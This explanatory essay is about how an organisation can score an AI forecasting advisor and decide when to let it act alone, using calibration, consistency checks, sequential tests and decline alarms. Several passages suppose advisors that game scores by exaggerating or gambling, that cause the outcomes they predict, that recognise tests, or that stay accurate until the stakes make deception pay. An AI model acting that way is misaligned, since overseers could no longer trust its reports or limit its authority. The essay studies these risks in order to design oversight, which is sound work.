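Even an accurate forecast may cause harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. An AI that always forecast 90% in such cases would cause most of the runs it predicted, but no calibration check could detect this because the AI would be perfectly calibrated.

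### Removing the reward

Overseers can change the scoring rule itself. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scores under which the expert's best report is as close as desired to the true probability. But the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as default, takeover and survival, no proper score can guarantee that the best report is this close to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with two outcomes.

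Boeken and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the uncertainty from the Brier loss, leaving only the gap between the forecast and the frequency. In the example with strong influence, the expected loss becomes zero for a report of 67% and 0.01 for a report of 100%, so the honest report scores better. To estimate the uncertainty, the overseer needs several outcomes for each forecast. If a purchasing department pools different suppliers to get them, an old weakness returns, because an advisor that reports 5% for every supplier would also score zero.

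Weakening the influence is easier. The department can keep reports away from banks and other customers, and ask for forecasts over periods too short for anyone to react. It can also seal a random tenth of the forecasts, unread, until the outcomes are known, and score only those. An advisor that doesn't know which forecasts are sealed then does best by reporting the risk as it would be if nobody read the report. Sealing has the same drawback as a holdout, because the department can't act on one warning in ten.

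Regular recalibration also helps, as long as the advisor doesn't plan around it. Suppose the advisor in the example with strong influence starts at 100%, then each quarter reports the previous quarter's default rate. Its reports fall to 90%, 83% and 78%, and approach 67%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts, because they treat past outcomes as fixed and don't reward the model for influencing outcomes.

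### Checking forecasts against one another

Some outcomes come too late to be useful, such as whether a supplier will survive for ten years. Others can never be observed, such as whether a supplier that the department rescued would otherwise have failed. The department can still check whether the advisor's forecasts are consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke even simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

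Suppose the department asks about the supplier in three separate sessions, and the advisor gives a 30% chance of default in the first 45 days, 20% in the next 45 days, and 60% over the whole 90 days. The first two add up to 50%, so the three forecasts can't all be right. Someone who could bet at these probabilities would buy a bet on each half of the period, for $0.30 and $0.20, and sell a bet on the whole period for $0.60, with each bet paying $1 if the supplier defaults in that time. They would keep $0.10 whether or not the supplier defaults, because in a default they would win $1 and owe $1.

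*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by dividing this guaranteed profit by the total amount staked. Here that is $0.10 on three $1 bets, or 0.033. Andrews and Sarkar explain that at least one of the probabilities must be wrong by at least this much, which for the advisor's three probabilities is 3.3 percentage points. The department learns this on the first day, before any outcome is known.

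*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, then correlated the violations with Brier losses on questions that had since resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency predicted accuracy perfectly.

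| Correlation with Brier loss | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check tests whether the chance of a missed loan payment, multiplied by the chance of default after a missed payment, equals the chance of both. It did best of the ten checks on the platform questions, so its 0.92 probably overstates how well it predicts accuracy. By this measure, the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test. A second way of measuring violations raised the combined figures to 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

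Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. The models' consistency and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But a large difference in consistency can accompany a small difference in accuracy. The least consistent model scored about 100 times worse on consistency than the most consistent one, while Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Simple consistency checks may no longer distinguish good models from each other. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two such checks. Andrews and Sarkar found more violations when the questions had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. The department should therefore ask linked questions about several dates or suppliers, with each question in a separate session.

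### Consistent and wrong

An advisor can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Suppose it reports a 40% chance that a supplier will survive and a 60% chance that it will default, made up of 35% for the first half of the period and 25% for the second. These numbers are consistent, but if similar suppliers default only 20% of the time, they all rest on the same misreading of the accounts. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is perfectly consistent even though it is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

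Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) worked with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Asking a language model to reconcile its forecasts removed the contradictions but raised the Brier loss by 4%. They had more success when they trained a model to read both the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. It removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the type, and cut the Brier loss by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the loss fell by only 2.7%.

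Training for accuracy may improve consistency more easily than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced contradictions, though nobody had trained it to be consistent.

Consistency checks sometimes expose a strategic advisor. If only the 90-day forecast can trigger a meeting, the advisor may exaggerate that forecast and answer the two 45-day questions honestly, which would produce the contradiction above. Any such contradiction proves there is an error. But an advisor that exaggerates all its related answers consistently will pass, so passing is only weak evidence of accuracy.

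### Questions that resolve sooner

The department can also score the advisor on proxy questions, whose answers come early and bear on the outcome the department cares about. Suppose the advisor gives a 70% chance that the supplier will miss its loan payment on day 30. It puts the risk of default at 80% if the supplier misses the payment and 13% if it doesn't, which implies an overall risk of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 13%, or about 60%. On day 30 the department can score the 70% forecast. If no other news has arrived, it can also check that the advisor now puts the risk of default at 80% or 13%, depending on whether the supplier missed the payment.

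Proxies can also replace a holdout. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on proxies that the decision maker will observe whichever action it takes. For example, an accountant might inspect every supplier within two weeks and grade its finances. If the department scores only the advisor's forecasts of these grades, it can always take the action that looks best.

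However, this rewards the advisor for predicting the accountant's grades, and an advisor that predicts grades or late deliveries well may not predict defaults well. The department has to check in its own log whether suppliers with bad grades later default more often, and whether advisors that predict grades well also predict defaults well. Until it has, a good proxy score should count for less than a good score on defaults.

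### Scoring an advisor by its peers

When no outcome or proxy will ever be available, peer prediction scores an advisor by how well its report predicts another source's report. Suppose a credit insurer flags 10% of all suppliers as risky, but 40% of those that the advisor flags and about 7% of the rest. The advisor's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which its report changes the probability of the insurer's report. If the advisor flags a supplier, it scores log(40/10), or 1.39, if the insurer flags the supplier too, and log(60/90), or −0.41, if the insurer doesn't. If the advisor has no evidence against a supplier, its expected score is about −0.29 for flagging it and about 0.01 for not flagging it. Flagging suppliers indiscriminately therefore lowers the advisor's expected score, provided the insurer reports honestly.

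*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on language models, using model size as a stand-in for quality. Larger models got higher scores across 85 subject areas, even though the evaluating model was small. Scores were also higher in subject areas where accuracy was higher. But the models answered questions rather than forecasting events, so the results don't show that peer scores would identify the best forecaster of defaults.

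Like WOMAC, peer prediction can penalise an advisor for being the only one to find the unpaid wages, and it would reward two copies of one model for making the same mistakes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that prediction markets that settle without any outcome are truthful only if the participants have a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same evidence. An AI advisor and a credit insurer may well have different priors. The department can treat a low peer score as a reason to ask the advisor for its evidence, but not as a reason to trust the advisor less.

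## Setting the rules for granting and withdrawing reliance

The department must still use its scores to decide when the advisor may place a back-up order without a buyer's approval, and when to withdraw that permission. Without it, a buyer can still act on the advisor's warning and place the order the same day, so a cautious rule mainly takes up staff time.

### Multiplying the evidence

The sample sizes worked out earlier hold only if the department checks the total once. A department that reviews its advisor every quarter needs a test it can check as often as it likes. For each forecast, it can divide the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome by the probability the baseline gave it, and multiply these ratios together, starting from 1. Against the 5% baseline, a 60% warning multiplies the product by 12 if the supplier defaults (the ratio found earlier for a single bold claim)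 and by 0.42 if it doesn't. A forecast of 5% leaves the product unchanged.

If the baseline is right, the product behaves like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. On average, a 60% warning multiplies it by 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 0.42, which is 1, and so does any other report. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise the average result would be more than $1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling your money, which has at most a 50% chance of ever happening in a series of fair bets. An advisor that has no information beyond a correct baseline therefore has at most a 5% chance of its product ever reaching 20, however bold its predictions are.

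The argument assumes that each bet ends before the next begins. If ten warnings were open during one recession, multiplying their ratios could count the recession ten times. For forecasts that resolve in the same quarter, the department can average the ratios and then multiply the quarterly averages. An average of fair bets is still fair, even if their outcomes are related. Averaging slows the test down, but a recession that the advisor predicted by luck then counts only once.

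### Gamblers who get through

An advisor can reach the 5% limit exactly by picking any supplier and claiming that the supplier is 100% certain to default. If the supplier does default, the product jumps from 1 to 20. If 40 vendors try this, about two will each earn a permission from one lucky guess.

An advisor can also gamble by being reassuring. One that reports a 0% chance of failure for every supplier passes if the first 59 all survive, which has a probability of 4.8%. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, describe a similar investment fund, which shows high returns by hiding a small chance of a large loss and so produces a false positive on standard tests of skill.

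The department can reduce both risks by counting attempts. If it tries 40 advisors, it should require a product of 800 (20 × 40), which keeps the chance that any of them passes by luck to at most 5%. The count should include versions that the vendor tried and dropped. Foster and colleagues make the same correction for Berkshire Hathaway, a successful investment company. On their test, the probability that luck alone would produce returns as good as Berkshire's is 0.00095. But if Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks, the corrected figure is 0.475 (0.00095 × 500), which is no evidence of skill.

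They also warn that fund managers can game a test based on the highest value a fund ever reached. The department should therefore use only the product's value on the review date.

The other remedy is to blend each forecast with the baseline before calculating the ratio. If the department gives the advisor's forecast 10% of the weight and the baseline 90%, a claim of 100% counts as 14.5%. A hit then multiplies the product by 2.9 instead of 20, and a miss multiplies it by 0.9 instead of zero. A gambler now needs at least three hits to pass. Its chance of passing within 15 such claims is about 0.6%, so there is about an 80% chance that none of the 40 gamblers would pass. The advisor that calls every supplier safe has a product of only 1.4 after 59 survivals. A gambler that never gives up still has a 2% to 5% chance of passing eventually, but its many misses will be in the log.

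Blending also delays reliance on good advisors. A 60% warning counts as 10.5%, so a hit multiplies the product by 2.1 and a miss by 0.94. If such warnings come true 60% of the time, the product takes about seven warnings to reach 20, compared with three without blending, and about 16 to reach 800.

A more serious drawback is that blending rewards exaggeration. Suppose the advisor believes that certain suppliers have a 20% risk. The blended forecast is 6.5% if it reports that belief, but 14.5%, which is closer to the belief, if it reports 100%. By exaggerating, the advisor reaches the passing score of 20 after about 23 reports instead of 75. The department should therefore also require the advisor's unblended reports to have a lower total Brier loss than the baseline. The exaggerating advisor would fail this test because its loss would exceed the baseline's by an average of 0.62 per report.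 Milder exaggeration could still pass both tests, so the vendor's fee and the advisor's influence weight should depend on a proper score, not on how quickly the advisor passes.

### When the baseline is wrong

The limit of 1 in 20 holds only if the baseline is right. Suppose 10% of suppliers now default but the department still uses 5%. In the unblended test, the gambler that claims certainty about one supplier passes 10% of the time. Even with blending, an advisor that reports 10% for every supplier will pass after about 630 of them, although its only information is that the department's figure is out of date. The department can prevent this by recalculating the baseline from its own log before each quarter's forecasts arrive. It can also require the advisor to beat the credit insurer's estimates.

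Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer a test that doesn't assume the baseline is right. It asks whether the advisor has been better than the baseline on average, using the Brier gain on each forecast:

evidence = exp[λ × total gain − ψ × total squared surprise]

A surprise is the difference between a gain and the average of the earlier gains. The overseer chooses λ between 0 and 0.5, and ψ is [−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4. If the advisor has never been better than the baseline on average, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever pattern the outcomes follow. Dropping the assumption makes the test slower. Even with the best choice of λ, an advisor whose 60% warnings come true 60% of the time would need more than 40 warnings to reach 20.

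Testing the average matters because a forecaster can beat the baseline occasionally and still be worse overall. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster that is slightly better every seventh day and much worse on the other days. With enough data, their method can detect very small differences. Over 25,165 baseball games, they found that betting odds had an average Brier loss between 0.0006 and 0.0027 lower than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. But they deliberately leave out strategic reporting.

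### Separate permissions for separate subjects

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 25 questions on each of six subjects, without access to news. GPT-5 had a Brier loss (lower is better) of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.26 on finance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.12 and 0.31. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. GPT-4.1 did worse on geopolitics (0.40) than on finance (0.33). The samples are small and the models are old, but the results suggest that an overseer can't assume which subject a model will do worse on.

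Even on the same task, one method's advantage over others can vary from place to place. Choe and Ramdas compared three methods of correcting rain forecasts. One beat the other two in Brussels but had no clear advantage over either in Frankfurt, London or Zurich.

The department should therefore keep a separate product for each subject. If an advisor has a product of 400 on late deliveries and 0.5 on defaults, multiplying them would give 200 and seem to justify relying on it for defaults, where it has done worse than the baseline. Tracking five subjects also gives an advisor five chances to pass by luck. Requiring a product of 100 in each subject keeps the chance of passing any of them by luck to at most 5%.

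Success in one subject can improve the advisor's starting point in another, but the advisor must still earn permission in the second subject with forecasts on that subject. Suppose success at predicting late deliveries raises the probability that the advisor is skilled at predicting defaults from 10% to 30%. To raise that probability to 90%, its default forecasts must then provide a likelihood ratio of 21 instead of 81.

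### Limits on the stakes

The advisor should not make decisions with higher stakes than those on which it earned its record, mainly because it might be like the enemy in Sobel's model, who gives accurate advice until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile.

Buyers often treat new suppliers with similar caution. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, cite a survey in which American firms buying from developing countries often began with small orders. In their model, a trial order is most worthwhile when the buyer is moderately confident in the supplier. The buyer should look elsewhere if the chance of success is very low and place the large order at once if it is very high. They also point out that a trial order reveals more when it closely resembles the real one. *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses partners who may betray each other.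 The stakes generally start low and grow, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and trustworthy ones can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

How fast the limit rises affects when a hostile advisor will lie. Suppose the advisor values a gain next quarter at 80% of the same gain now. It does better to wait if the limit rises by more than 25% a quarter. If the limit rises more slowly, the advisor does best to lie at once, while the stakes are small. A perfectly patient advisor would still wait until the limit reached its maximum, so the maximum should be an amount the department can afford to lose.

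To earn a higher limit, the advisor can report on larger contracts while a buyer makes the decisions. A simulated emergency would be a poorer test, because AI models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that a high-stakes task may itself reveal to a model that it is being tested, because models probably don't yet do such work.

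An advisor that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. The risk may therefore be small for most advisors, but a department can't easily tell whether its own is an exception, so the advisor's behaviour in small real decisions is better evidence than its behaviour in large simulated ones.

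### Detecting a decline

An advisor that earned its permission honestly can later get worse, for example if its data goes out of date or the economy changes. The running product is slow to reflect this because earlier successes keep it high.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, study tests designed to detect a change. One of them, known as CUSUM, keeps a score that the department can update after each 60% warning:

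new score = likelihood ratio for decline × the larger of the old score and 1

Suppose a healthy advisor's 60% warnings come true 60% of the time, and a declining advisor's come true only 20% of the time. A hit multiplies the score by 20/60, or a third, and a miss multiplies it by 80/40, or 2. Five misses in a row raise the score from 1 to 32, which is past the department's alarm threshold of 20.

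Treating any score below 1 as 1 keeps old successes from delaying the alarm when a new problem appears. Without this step, 12 hits and 8 misses would leave the score at about 1/2,000, and triggering the alarm would take 16 more misses in a row.

Shin and colleagues prove that with an alarm threshold of 20, a healthy advisor issues at least 20 warnings on average before a false alarm. In this example the average is about 100. If the advisor declines, the alarm comes after about eight warnings on average. A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms.

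| Alarm threshold | Average warnings before a false alarm | Average warnings before a decline triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 8 |

The department could instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. But Shin and colleagues point out that the test would then typically take longer to detect a decline the later it occurred.

The score also misses some kinds of decline. If 40% of the warnings still come true, the score tends to fall, so an alarm could take a long time to trigger. The score doesn't count defaults that the advisor failed to predict, so the department needs a second score for those.

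### Quick or slow withdrawal

The right alarm threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm suspends the advisor's permission for ten warnings, and a buyer spends $5,000 of time checking each one, so a false alarm costs $50,000. The permission covers orders that cost $80,000 each and save $200,000 if the supplier defaults. Once the advisor's reliability declines, following it loses $40,000 per warning on average. With a threshold of 20, the buyer follows about four more of these warnings than with a threshold of 5, which costs about $150,000 extra per decline. The higher threshold is still cheaper if the advisor issues more than about 80 warnings before declining, because it causes fewer false alarms.

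If each bad warning cost $1 million, the advisor would have to stay in use for about 2,000 warnings for the slower alarm to be cheaper. If the only harm were a needless $500 watch-list entry, the slower alarm would nearly always be better. The department can use both thresholds for one advisor, suspending its power over large orders when the score reaches 5 and over small orders when it reaches 20. A single miss only doubles the score, so it can't by itself cause the overreaction that people risk when they judge errors without a procedure.

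Similarly, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of its international banking rules, lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank's model sets a daily loss limit that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days in 250. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why one cut-off isn't enough. Rejecting every model with five or more excesses in 250 days would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models but still accept 12.8% of models whose limits are exceeded on 3% of days.

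The Basel Committee therefore uses three zones. Up to four excesses put a bank in the green zone, generally with no consequence. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where it must hold more capital and the supervisor should encourage it to provide more information about the model. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the capital requirement rises further and the supervisor may ban the model. Individual trading desks can also lose permission to use the model while the rest of the bank keeps it.

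The department needs a way to reinstate a suspended advisor, or it will never discover that a suspension was a mistake. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a trading desk that fails a test of how closely its model matches actual results can use the model again once it returns to the green zone and has met the limits on excesses for 12 months. The department could keep logging the suspended advisor's reports and restore its lowest permission if at least five of the next ten warnings it makes with 60% confidence come true. A well-calibrated advisor would have an 83% chance of passing, while one whose warnings come true only 20% of the time would have a 3% chance.

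An advisor should be able to regain permission this way only if its mistakes were honest. If the department finds that the advisor deliberately misreported its beliefs, accurate reports on small contracts shouldn't restore its permission.

### After a model update

A vendor can change an AI advisor overnight without changing its name. The Basel Committee requires a one-year test report before a supervisor approves a bank's model. Past events make a poor test of an AI advisor, so the department can instead require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version running for one more quarter. If both versions give nearly the same probabilities for hundreds of suppliers, the department has good evidence that the new version works like the old one, even before any outcomes are known.

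If the reports differ, the running product should start again at 1, but trust need not fall all the way back to the level for an unknown advisor. Suppose the department is almost certain that the old version was skilled. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the new version kept this skill, and otherwise gives it the same 10% chance of being skilled as an unknown advisor. The department's trust in the new version is then 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 64%. One bold hit would raise this to 96%, and one bold miss would lower it to 43%. Until the new version has its own record, it should keep only the permissions where a mistake would do little harm.

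### One advisor's history

Suppose the department has tried no other advisor, and the vendor commits to one version before the trial. The trial covers 20 small suppliers, and a default by any of them would cost at most $200,000. The advisor issues about one 60% warning a quarter and otherwise reports the 5% baseline. Before the first forecast, the department sets rules that use a 10% blend and require both a product of 20 and a lower total Brier loss than the baseline's.

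| Event | Running product | What the advisor may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 | Add suppliers to the watch list |
| Bold hit | 2.1 | Add suppliers to the watch list |
| Bold miss | 2.0 | Add suppliers to the watch list |
| Six more warnings, four of them right | 34 | Also place back-up orders up to $20,000 |
| Model update | 1 | Add suppliers to the watch list |

The first warning comes true. Trust rises from 10% to 57%, and the buyers want to let the advisor place orders, but the advisor's product is only 2.1. The next supplier survives, and a manager wants to drop the advisor. Trust falls to 36%, still well above where it started, and the decline score is only 2, so the trial continues.

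After two years, five of the eight warnings have come true. The product is 34 and the Brier loss is 2.64 lower than the baseline's, so the advisor may now place small orders with suppliers whose default would cost up to $200,000. Buyers acted on its warnings throughout the trial, so the main drawback of waiting was the time it took them.

The vendor then replaces the model. When both versions assess the same 20 suppliers, the old one issues one bold warning and the new one issues three. The department suspends the permission to place orders and restarts the product. Before any of these forecasts resolve, the new version reports a 60% risk that a supplier outside the trial will default. The default would cost $2 million, and a back-up order would cost $200,000.

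The department puts its trust in the new version at 64%. If skilled and unskilled versions issue such warnings equally often, the probability of default is 0.64 × 60% + 0.36 × 5%, or about 40%, well above the 10% at which the order is worth placing. But the decision far exceeds the authority the advisor has earned, and would have even before the update. So a buyer reads the filing behind the warning, finds that it supports the claim, and places the order.
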